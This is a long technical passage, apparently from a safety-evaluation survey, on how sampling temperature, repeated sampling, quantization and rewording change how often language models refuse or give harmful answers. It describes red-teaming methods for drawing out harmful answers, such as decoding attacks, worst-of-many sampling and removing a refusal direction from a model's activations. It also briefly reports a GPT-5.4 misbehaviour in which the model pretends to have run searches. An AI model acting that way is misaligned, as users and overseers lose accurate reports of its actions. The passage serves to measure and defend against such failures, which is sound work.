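Real attackers can write prompts however they like, so the attacker's temperature doesn't have to match the settings users get. The prompts only have to stay readable and still make the intended request. *T* = 1 with no cut-off is a sensible start. A developer trying higher values could use Tava's limit of 5% invalid attacks. If the attacks are readable but all alike, it is better to change the reward, the seed prompts or the attacker's instructions than to keep raising the temperature.

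The defender should mostly sample at the deployed settings and give several answers to each attack. A greedy defender is useful for a quick first pass to find the prompts on which a harmful answer is already the most likely. It is a poor choice for the whole of training unless users also get greedy answers.

For preference pairs, the developer can sample a few hundred prompts at three or four temperatures and count how many pairs are nearly identical and how many rejected answers are broken. The best temperature is probably the lowest one at which most pairs differ in a way that matters. If broken answers are removed before ranking, the worst readable answer becomes the rejected one. The consistency measure from *InCo-DPO* should work as a filter for broken answers. In a 100-token answer, one unlikely token that leads the model to comply, 6 logits below the most likely token, lowers the measure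 by only about 6%, while five nonsense tokens that are each 20 logits below lower it by 63%.

A simple early check for whether a loop has narrowed is to count how many attacks share an opening. In Tava's follow-up, the share of attacks that began with the same four words rose from at most 16% to over 80%, while the variety of three-word sequences hardly changed. Word overlap therefore doesn't reveal the narrowing, and neither does attack success, which rises as variety falls. A developer can also track the spread of embeddings and the share of attacks that use the most common tactic. All these measurements need a fixed attacker temperature, or a rise in temperature will look like a recovery.

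The defender should also face attacks from outside the self-play loop. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best defender gave harmful answers to 4.7% of requests in one standard benchmark, but to 24.0% of a collection of human-written jailbreaks, which its own attacker had apparently never learned to imitate.

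## Measuring how refusals change with temperature

In the refuse-or-comply example, the failure rate rises 13-fold between *T* = 0.7 and *T* = 1. The effect looks less clear in measurements on real models. One large benchmark found that temperature hardly affected refusals, but later studies found unstable verdicts on up to half of the requests. Most of this conflict comes from comparing the average failure rate over a set of requests with the failure rate on each request.

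### Average rates change little

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, tested 56 models on 440 unsafe instructions spread evenly over 44 topics. They sampled one answer per instruction, mostly at *T* = 0.7 with no top-p cut-off, and then repeated the test on six models with greedy decoding. The share of instructions that each model fulfilled was:

| Model | *T* = 0.7 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
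| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 23% |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 36% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 21% |
| Vicuna-7B | 32% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 65% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 65% |

They concluded that greedy decoding had no significant effect on refusals. The changes are small and go in both directions, and four of the six models complied slightly more often with greedy decoding. Adding a system prompt that stressed safety changed the rates by up to 16 points, far more than temperature did.

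Xie and colleagues also ran 26 models three times each at the same settings and found that the rates barely varied. But a model's rate can stay steady even if its decisions on many individual instructions are random. If a model decided 100 of the 440 instructions by coin toss, the number it fulfilled would typically vary by only about 5 from run to run, or 1.1 percentage points, because most of the tosses would cancel out.

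In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) gave nine open-weight models 989 adversarial prompts about financial misconduct at three temperatures. They counted an answer as a failure if at least two of three grader models found that it disclosed usable harmful detail. Failure rates rose slightly but fairly consistently with temperature.

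| Model | Greedy | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| domyn-small-9B | 87.9% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.4% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 91.7% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53.3% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 79.1% | 84.1% | 82.5% |

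With 989 answers, chance can move a rate near 88% by about a point, so most of these changes would be weak evidence on their own. But seven of the nine models have their three rates in rising order. If temperature had no effect, each model would have a one in six chance of showing that order, and seven of nine would show it about once in 10,000 tries. The effect is probably real, but it is under 3 points for most of these models.

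The prompts were also hard, and every model failed on them more often than not. As shown earlier, a higher temperature makes likely failures rarer and unlikely ones more common. The average reflects only the net effect, which may be why it rose for most models and fell for Qwen3-8B. Dimino and colleagues suggest instead that randomness disrupts a small model's coherence. Per-prompt rates would help distinguish these explanations.

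The effect of temperature also seems to depend on the type of model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared *T* = 0 with *T* = 0.7 over five random seeds. Average harmfulness was higher at 0.7 for every Llama-based model but not discernibly different for the Mistral-based ones.

### Verdicts on single requests change a lot

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature. This produced 20 answers per prompt from each model, or 70,080 in all. A grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the 20 answers received more than one label for 18% to 28% of the prompts.

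Part of that comes from pooling four temperatures. Within a single temperature, the share of prompts with more than one label in five answers was:

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

Even greedy decoding gave mixed labels on 5% to 12% of the prompts. Larsen attributes this to rounding on the graphics chips, as described earlier for commercial services. The increase in mixed labels from greedy decoding to *T* = 1 is a better measure of what temperature adds, and it ranges from 6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B to 18 for Llama-3.1-8B.

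Most of these flips are probably less alarming than a model that refuses a request for a weapon and then grants it. Larsen's summary describes a flip as refusing in some configurations and complying in others, but his definition also counts a change between refusal and partial compliance. The unstable prompts were heavily concentrated in one category, too. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were highly unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. None of the 15 self-harm prompts were. (Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, and disagreements between graders add some noise to the labels.)

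*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained models to commit to a label for each request before answering it, then drew 12 answers per harmful request over a grid of temperature, top-p and top-k values. In some Qwen3 models, 20% to 30% of the labels differed from the label chosen by greedy decoding. All of these changes were between refusing outright and redirecting the user to something safe, and the attack success rate stayed at zero.

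Flip rates also depend on how many answers the tester draws per prompt. If each answer gets one of two verdicts, the chance that a prompt gets both follows the same formula as the share of useful groups in GRPO. For a prompt that the model complies with 5% of the time, five answers will include both verdicts 23% of the time, and twenty answers will 64% of the time. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of answers per prompt.

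The largest of these studies, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), measured both average failure rates and decision instability. It tested nine models from six families at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and three levels of numerical precision. A panel of six models graded about 322,000 answers from 161 configurations. For the more vulnerable models, decision instability rose sharply with temperature and reached 53.0% at *T* = 1, even where the average failure rate changed only modestly. The same models, prompts and graders can thus show both a small change in the average, as in *SORRY-Bench*, and a large rise in instability, as in Larsen.

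### Repeating a famous experiment

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that changing the decoding settings was enough to break the safety training of open-weight models. Their headline result for Llama 2 13B Chat was an 89% success rate on 100 malicious requests, against 31% for a leading attack that optimises the wording of the prompt. (They also proposed a training remedy, which belongs with the later discussion of reducing a model's dependence on temperature.)

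Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the two percentages measure different things. Huang's group drew eight answers per request from each of 49 decoding configurations, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the worst of the 392, and the attack counted as successful on that request if a second model judged that answer harmful. The rival attack got one answer per request. If a model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 independent answers is 98%. The 89% could therefore reflect a model that often gives harmful answers at certain settings, or one that occasionally gives them at every setting.

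To find out which, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, with the same 100 requests and 49 configurations. They drew 49 answers for every request at each configuration, enough to estimate a separate failure rate for each request. The original temperatures stopped at 1, so they added 1.5 and 2. This produced about 250,000 answers per model.

For the 13B model, the one-shot failure rate averaged over the 100 requests stayed near 20% in every configuration except those with the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one failure in 49 answers rose with temperature and with looser top-k and top-p limits. As temperature rose, many individual requests failed less often, while others went from a practically zero chance of failure to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled in the average, but 49 draws are enough to turn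 a small chance into a likely failure, so the at-least-once rate went up.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding configuration doesn't raise the success rate by itself, and that the increase comes from combining high-entropy settings with many attempts. This is a convincing criticism of the original comparison, but it is a little too strong as a general claim about temperature, because their own 7B model showed a clearer upward trend in its one-shot rate. The settings still matter for red teaming, since a higher temperature exposed failures on more requests even with the number of attempts fixed at 49. Huang's group were right that testing at one setting misses a lot, but their figure couldn't separate the effect of the settings from the effect of making 392 attempts.

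The replication also showed that repetition alone can produce a high success rate, which matters to anyone evaluating a new attack. On a second set of 160 prompts, sampling Llama 2 7B Chat repeatedly at *T* = 2, with no jailbreak, produced at least one answer graded as harmful for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which used a different grader, the best method scored 88% on the same model. Neither figure is a good measure of danger, because the prompts include harmless questions, such as how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of ten prompts about political activities to be a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test.

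### How a flat average hides the change

A small model of 100 requests reproduces the pattern. The logit for compliance is 1.66 higher than the logit for refusal on 20 of the requests and 3.18 lower on the other 80. The model has no nonsense tokens and no cut-off.

| Temperature | Average failure rate | Requests with mixed verdicts in 5 answers | Requests with at least one failure in 49 answers |
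|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.9% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 19.1% | 11% | 52% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 26% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 23.6% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 65% | Nearly 100% |

At *T* = 0.3, the model complies with the first 20 requests almost every time and with the other 80 almost never. At *T* = 1, it complies with the first group 84% of the time and with the second group 4% of the time. Failures per 100 answers fall from about 20 to about 17 in the first group and rise from almost none to about 3 in the second, so the average failure rate stays at about 20%. But if a request with a 4% chance of compliance is sampled 49 times, the model complies at least once 86% of the time.

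Each study would measure a different column. A benchmark like *SORRY-Bench*, which takes one answer per request, would show no difference between greedy decoding and *T* = 0.7. Larsen's method would show that a quarter of the verdicts are unstable at *T* = 1. Repeated sampling would show that nearly every request can fail. These results can all be correct, although the logits here are chosen to show the effect and real requests differ far more from one another.

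Changes in failure rates don't always cancel out in the average. They did here because some requests already failed most of the time, and those failures became less common as temperature rose. A well-trained model that favors refusal by 6 logits on every request has no such group, so its average failure rate rises 13-fold between *T* = 0.7 and *T* = 1. A benchmark of 440 prompts with one answer each would still be unlikely to detect that rise, because the expected number of failures only goes from 0.08 to about 1. A benchmark average can therefore miss the effect on weak models because the changes offset each other, and on strong models because the changes are too small.

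An early experiment on ordinary rule-following suggests that a model's consistency can vary widely between requests. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023) tested Llama 2 7B 32 times on each of 1,695 cases at *T* = 0.9. The model passed every time on 224 cases, failed every time on 266, and had mixed results on the other 1,205 (71%). Its average score was 12.4% lower than with greedy decoding, but an average doesn't show how many cases had mixed results.

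Single examples are even less reliable than averages. *Q-resafe* (2025) shows a Llama 2 model giving a safe answer at *T* = 0.9 and a harmful one at *T* = 0.7, and concludes that lowering the temperature was enough to get past its safety training. Lowering the temperature can do this whenever compliance is the more likely outcome. But if the model failed 20% of the time at both temperatures, 16% of pairs would still have a safe answer at 0.9 and a harmful one at 0.7. Showing that temperature was responsible would require many answers at each setting.

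### Failure rates can rise and then fall

Failures don't have to become more common all the way up. Suppose the model's scores are 5 for refusing, 3 for complying and −6 for each of 1,000 nonsense tokens. The probabilities at a single step are:

| Temperature | Refuses | Complies | Nonsense | Compliance as a share of readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | Almost 0% | 1.8% |
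| 1 | 86.8% | 11.8% | 1.4% | 11.9% |
| 1.5 | 52.2% | 13.8% | 34.1% | 20.9% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 6.7% | 74.9% | 26.9% |

Dividing the formula for compliance through by its own term shows why there is a peak:

$$p_{\text{comply}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2/T} + 1000\,e^{-9/T}}$$

The term *e*^(2/*T*) is the likelihood of refusal relative to compliance, which falls as the temperature rises. The last term is the relative likelihood of nonsense, which grows. Compliance is most common where the sum of these two terms is smallest, at a temperature of 11/ln 4,500, or about 1.31, where it reaches 15.1%. As the temperature rises, fewer answers are readable, but a growing share of the readable ones comply. A tester who tried only *T* = 1 and *T* = 2 would see less compliance at the higher temperature and wrongly conclude that raising it makes the model safer.

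The peak comes at a lower temperature for longer answers, because one nonsense token can spoil the whole text. If the same 1,000 nonsense tokens are each 11 logits below the best token at each of 100 steps, the share of answers that comply and contain no nonsense peaks at about 7%, near *T* = 0.8. The best temperature for finding a failure therefore depends on the length of the answer as well as on the model.

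Larsen may have measured a fall of this kind within the normal range of temperatures. Llama-3.1-8B complied least often at *T* = 1 (3.0%), although its verdicts were also least stable there. He suggests that some of its answers had become too incoherent to count as compliance. Compliant answers may also have decreased on prompts with a high compliance rate, such as those about copyright, by more than they increased on safer prompts. Dimino and colleagues' result for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 is weaker evidence of a fall, because the drop from its peak of 84.1% at *T* = 0.5 to 82.5% is small enough to be chance.

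There is decent evidence from ordinary questions that high temperatures mainly keep models from completing answers, rather than making completed answers wrong. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared 13 models at temperatures up to 1.3. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 1.3, but the answers it completed on one set of exam questions were 78.9% accurate, the same as with greedy decoding on those questions. For Qwen3.5, accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 84.7% for greedy decoding. The comparison is imperfect because the completed answers may be the ones where the model's confidence was highest. Average accuracy can also stay level while results on single questions become less predictable.

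### Compressed models

Companies that run open-weight models often quantize them to save memory, so a deployed model may differ from the tested one in precision as well as temperature. The effects of the two changes could compound. For example, if quantization cut refusal's lead from 6 logits to 4, the failure rate would rise from 0.25% to 1.8% at *T* = 1, and to 6.5% if the operator also raised the temperature to 1.5.

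Prasad and Pal tested for this and mostly didn't find it. Reducing the weights to 4 bits left the average failure rate the same or lower in seven of nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Their index of how far the two changes compound ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so together the changes usually did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and sometimes less. These results are reassuring about standard quantization of well-trained models at temperatures up to 1, but they are weaker evidence about rare failures, which an average failure rate can miss for the reasons above.

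More aggressive compression can seriously weaken refusals, and temperature then adds little to the damage. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the cache in which a model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens. In some models, this overturned a large share of refusals even under greedy decoding. Sampling at *T* = 0.6 on 520 harmful requests changed that share by less than 5 percentage points in all four models tested, and the largest change was a reduction. The paper concludes that greedy decoding closely estimates the damage. That seems fair for the average, but the test used a top-p of 0.9, which removes many of the unlikely tokens that a rare failure would require.

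Sampling can work better than greedy decoding for a badly compressed model. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reduced to 2 bits got stuck in a loop in 28.8% of its answers under greedy decoding and 18.0% at *T* = 0.6. Its accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0% with sampling. An 8-billion-parameter version looped in more than 90% of its answers at both settings. These results are for reasoning tasks, not refusals.

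### Insecure code

A coding model can write a program that works but contains a security hole, even when no one asks for anything harmful. A benchmark's sampling temperature also affects which of these failures it can detect.

Li Huang, Zhongxin Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGuard*, trained five coding models to write more secure programs. They sampled 100 programs for each of 18 test tasks, using unit tests to check whether a program worked and a code scanner to look for vulnerabilities. Before training, 69.6% of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's programs worked and were secure, 21.4% worked but were insecure, and 9.0% didn't work. With their method, the share that worked but were insecure fell to 5.9%, while the share that didn't work rose to 13.4%, so it is useful to report the two kinds of failure separately.

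They sampled at *T* = 0.1 with a top-p of 0.95, so a hundred programs per task show much less variety than one would expect. When the model chooses between a secure and an insecure line of code, and the software applies temperature before top-p, an option with a probability below about 43% at *T* = 1 is never sampled. The insecure programs in the test are therefore mostly ones that the model was about as likely as not to write, and rarer mistakes would hardly ever show up.

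The test can overstate or understate how often the model writes insecure code at *T* = 1. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model picks the insecure line 60% of the time in one task and 10% of the time in another, for an average of 35%. At the test settings, it picks the insecure line every time in the first task and never in the second, for an average of 50%. If it instead picked the insecure line 40% of the time in the first task at *T* = 1, the test would find no insecure code, but users at that temperature would get it 25% of the time. *DeepGuard* doesn't vary the temperature, so its results can't show how large the error is for real models, or whether the training also removes the less likely vulnerabilities.

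Code benchmarks also tend to count repeated attempts in the opposite way from red teaming. They often measure the chance that at least one of *k* programs is good, which suits a programmer who tests several and keeps the best. If one program in five is insecure, ten attempts will almost certainly include a secure one, but they also have an 89% chance of including an insecure one. That risk should matter to a company that accepts generated code without much review.

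### Frontier models and long tasks

The evidence on refusals comes from models that are small, old or both. Larsen tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Dimino and colleagues tested models with at most 72 billion, because larger ones would have taken much more computing power. Chouldechova and colleagues used Llama 2, which came out in 2023. Outsiders can't simply repeat the experiments on the newest commercial models, because Google's API now ignores a custom temperature and Anthropic's rejects it.

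Researchers who have varied the temperature of recent commercial models have mostly measured ability. *3DCodeBench* (2026) had three Gemini 3 models write code for three-dimensional objects at temperatures from 0 to 2. The quality of Gemini 3 Pro's work was largely flat up to 1.5 and dropped only at 2.0. If strong models generally stay coherent at 1.5, a developer could search for rare failures at that temperature without getting too many incoherent responses. *First Things First* (2026) varied the temperature of a commercial Doubao model from 0 to 1 and found that its tendency to refuse was stable. But it tested how agents prioritise the requirements of a task, and refusing a harmful request may depend on quite different training.

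Turning off a model's reasoning to control its temperature is a poor workaround, because reasoning itself affects how often the model gives unsafe answers. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, which is as large as most of the temperature effects on average failure rates.

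Temperature had a large effect in one experiment on agents, which work through many steps with tools, though the experiment didn't measure safety. *Scrouting* (2026) trained a model to search a code repository and report the files relevant to a task. On 450 tasks, the model found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 at *T* = 0.9. Almost all of the difference came from how often it reported anything. It gave a result on 21% of the tasks with greedy decoding and 72% with sampling, though the greedy results were slightly better. If temperature can change how readily an agent gives an answer, it might also change how readily an agent deletes a file or asks for permission first, but the experiment didn't test that.

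Small differences per step could add up over a long task. Suppose an agent choosing between two actions at each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the harmful one at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.7, that chance falls to about 1 in 19,000. A test of single steps would need thousands of samples to detect the difference. Over 500 independent steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 39% at *T* = 1 and 2.6% at *T* = 0.7. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent may undo a mistake or build on it. The true gap could therefore be smaller or larger.

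The closest any of these studies came to a long task was a test in which Dimino and colleagues let an attacker model revise its prompts for up to five rounds. The failure rate of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B rose from 53.3% to 95.9%, whereas raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had added only 0.6 points. However, they ran the conversations with greedy decoding, so it remains unknown whether temperature matters more after several rounds than after one. A developer with full access to a frontier model could find out by running the same long tasks at several temperatures, repeating each many times, and recording the first step at which each run went wrong.

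## Deciding how many samples to draw and at which temperature

The refusal studies in the previous section drew between 1 and 392 answers per request, and their results depended on that number as well as on temperature. Testers have to choose both before starting a new study, and the right choice depends on whether they want to estimate how often users will encounter a failure or find out whether the model can fail in that way at all.

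Estimating how often a model fails in use requires the deployed settings and prompts like the ones users send. A search for failures can use a higher temperature or odd wording, because any failure it finds exists, whatever its rate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between estimating rare events and exploring them. The two kinds of results aren't interchangeable, since the share of failures in a search isn't the rate users will see, and an estimate that finds no failures doesn't show that the model has none.

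### Estimating what users will see

OpenAI estimated misbehaviour rates on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. Grader models then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For three releases in the GPT-5 series, the resulting forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rates measured after release.

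The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own conversations. Most of the large errors remained, so the prompts hadn't caused them. They suspect the cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the one in production, which they have since fixed. A pipeline involves much more than temperature, but this is good evidence that the wrong set-up can spoil an estimate even when the prompts are right.

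On average, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, so it is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data.

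### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a tester draws *n* independent answers and none of them fails. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. Zero failures in 3,000 answers is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in 10 million requests. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million requests, the tester would need 30 million answers without a failure.

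The bound means that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, 3,000 answers with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. The bound's numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three, so one failure in 3,000 answers gives an upper bound of 0.16%.

A tester looking for an unfamiliar kind of failure needs more samples, because one odd answer among thousands is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed they would recognise a new misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the smallest rate they could expect to detect was 0.00286%, nearly seven times the 3/*n* bound. A misbehaviour just below that threshold would still occur about 286 times in 10 million conversations.

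### More prompts, more samples or more temperatures

The bound applies only to the prompts and settings that the tester sampled. Suppose the model fails a quarter of the time on 1% of users' prompts and never on the rest, so that one answer in 400 fails on average. A tester who draws 100 answers to each of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of picking none of the failing prompts. The tester would then see no failures in 10,000 answers, and the 3/*n* rule would give a bound of 0.03%, about eight times too low. With one answer to each of 10,000 prompts, the tester would see about 25 failures.

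In general, with *m* prompts and *k* answers to each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}$$

where *B* is the variance of the failure rate between prompts and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over prompts. For a fixed total of *mk* answers, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as the number of prompts grows. One answer per prompt is therefore best if prompts are free. If a new prompt costs *C* times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per prompt is the square root of *CW*/*B*. In the example, *W*/*B* is about 3, so a prompt that costs as much as 100 answers justifies about 17 answers.

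Sampling at extra temperatures doesn't help with this kind of estimate. Splitting 3,000 answers evenly across three temperatures leaves 1,000 at the deployed temperature, so the bound there rises from 0.1% to 0.3%.

For a search, by contrast, new wordings are often the best use of compute. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. The rewordings could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. No practical number of extra samples would make up that difference, and a higher temperature wouldn't either. In the refuse-or-comply example, going from *T* = 1 to *T* = 1.5 raises the failure rate only about sevenfold.

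Most of that sevenfold gain disappears if the whole answer is sampled at the higher temperature, because long answers fill up with nonsense. Raising the temperature only where the model decides whether to refuse works better. With the 50,000 nonsense tokens of the earlier example, sampling just the first token at *T* = 1.5 and the rest at *T* = 1 gives a readable harmful answer about 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% when all 100 tokens are sampled at *T* = 1.2 and 0.25% when all are sampled at *T* = 1. Raising the temperature only at the decision requires the tester to know roughly where it happens, which is harder for a reasoning model or an agent.

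Here is how a developer might spend 20,000 answers on the refuse-or-comply model, which users get at *T* = 1 with no cut-off:

1. **Choose the failure rate that matters.** If it is 0.03%, ruling it out takes 3/0.0003, or 10,000, clean answers.
2. **Spend 10,000 answers on the estimate.** Draw 10,000 different prompts from real traffic and sample one answer to each at the deployed settings.
3. **Spend 5,000 on the search.** Take 200 risky requests, write five wordings of each, and sample five answers to each wording, with the first token at *T* = 1.5. If refusal leads by 6 logits, five answers have an 8% chance of including a failure, compared with 1.2% if the first token is also at *T* = 1.
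4. **Spend 5,000 on the 20 weakest prompts.** Draw 250 new answers to each at the deployed settings. The old answers won't do, because the developer chose these prompts for having failed. A prompt with one failure in five answers seems to fail 20% of the time, but its rate for users may be only 0.25%.
5. **Report the three results separately.** Only step 2 gives a rate for all traffic. Step 4 gives rates for particular prompts, and step 3 gives a list of failures with no rate attached.

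If the provider fixes the temperature, step 3 has to use the deployed settings. The developer could then divide the 5,000 answers among 25 wordings of each request, drawing one answer per wording.

### Carrying a failure to another temperature

A tester who finds a failure at one temperature can sometimes work out how often it happens at another. When the model has only two options, the odds formula from the section on rollouts is enough. A failure rate of 1.8% at *T* = 1.5 means odds of 1 to 55. Raising those odds to the power 1.5 gives 1 to 403, or a rate of 0.25% at *T* = 1.

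Sampling at a higher temperature can greatly reduce the number of answers a tester needs. A thousand answers at *T* = 1 contain two or three failures on average, so the estimated failure rate will typically be off by about 63%. A thousand answers at *T* = 1.5 contain about 18 failures, and if the tester reweights them as described below, the converted rate will typically be off by about 23%. Direct sampling at *T* = 1 would need about 7,400 answers to be as accurate.

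For an answer *x* of *L* tokens, the tester multiplies one ratio per token to get the answer's weight:

$$w(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{p_{\text{deployed}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{sampled}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here *x*_{<*t*} stands for the prompt and everything the model wrote before token *t*. In this method, called importance sampling, the estimated failure rate at the deployed settings is the total weight of the failed answers divided by the number of answers, failed or not. In the two-option example, each failure has a weight of 0.14, so 18 failures in 1,000 answers have a total weight of about 2.5.

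The weights become erratic as answers get longer. Suppose every token is a choice between two words, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at *T* = 1. The table gives the effective sample size, as a share of the answers drawn, when a tester samples at a higher temperature and reweights to *T* = 1:

| Sampling temperature | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 78% | 30% | 0.2% |
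| 1.5 | 37% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |

At *T* = 1.5, a thousand 100-token answers have an effective sample size of about seven after importance weighting. Each extra token multiplies the average squared weight by the same factor, so the effective sample size shrinks exponentially with length. A few rare answers carry nearly all the weight. Most batches contain none of these answers and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional batch contains one and gives an estimate that is far too high. Raising the temperature for only the first token avoids this problem, because the probability ratio for every later token is exactly 1.

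Reweighting also fails if a cut-off rule removed the failure from the samples. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) shows that, at a single step, the correction is exact for the tokens the rule keeps but recovers nothing from those it discards. The same problem arises in training, for which *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives two remedies: apply the sampler's cut-off in the training program as well, or sample with no cut-off. The second remedy is the one for testers. Reweighting still works if the service has a cut-off and the tester's sampler doesn't, provided that the tester applies the cut-off when computing the deployed probabilities. Answers that users can't get then receive a weight of zero.

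Finally, the formula needs the probability of every token the model sampled, including any hidden reasoning. Many commercial services withhold these probabilities. For an open-weight model, the tester can compute them by running the saved answers through the model again.

Finding no failures in samples drawn at high temperature doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate for users, because failures that are the most likely output may be more common at the deployed settings.

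### Better ways to sample rare failures

Raising the temperature is a crude way to search for harmful answers because it makes every unlikely token more likely, harmful or not. Angell and colleagues instead sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They found a direction associated with refusal in the model's activations, partly removed it, and reweighted the resulting answers with the same kind of ratio. To keep the weights under control, they could mix the unsafe model's probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

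The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. This comparison is less convincing for the rarest failures, because the reference figures came from only 10,000 direct samples per request. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use the unsafe model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy the promising ones and drop some of the others. Suppose that 2 of 100 unfinished answers have begun to comply, and each answer has a weight of 0.01. The method might continue with 50 copies of the compliant beginnings and 50 refusals. Each compliant copy would then have a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, so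 the group still counts for 2%. The final estimate is the total weight of the failures. It is correct on average however the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it noisy.

They tested it on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts from one prompt. Each run used 14,336 samples. The best groupings used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later. With these, the average estimate over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference rate, but single runs were much less reliable, with a standard deviation about 1.6 times the rate. This is a modest gain over direct sampling, which would need twice as many samples to do as well. Grouping by the toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling.

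On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers, the benefit was greater for rarer failures. For requests about illegal goods, where the reference rate was 0.25%, the estimates varied by about 0.07 percentage points between runs, less than half the variation expected from direct sampling. For disinformation, where the rate was 2.6%, they varied by about 0.5 points, much the same as with direct sampling. There were only five runs of each, but it seems sensible to use direct sampling for failures above 1% or so.

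The method also helps if the definition of a failure changes later. Every continuation comes from the original model, so a tester can regrade the saved answers to get a new estimate. When Liu, Didier and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, their reused samples gave estimates within about 14% of the new rate. Samples from two other methods, which had targeted the old definition, gave estimates about 60% off.

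### Forecasting the worst prompt

These methods estimate the failure rate on prompts the tester already has. A deployed model will receive far more prompts, and a few of them may be much more dangerous than any in the test.

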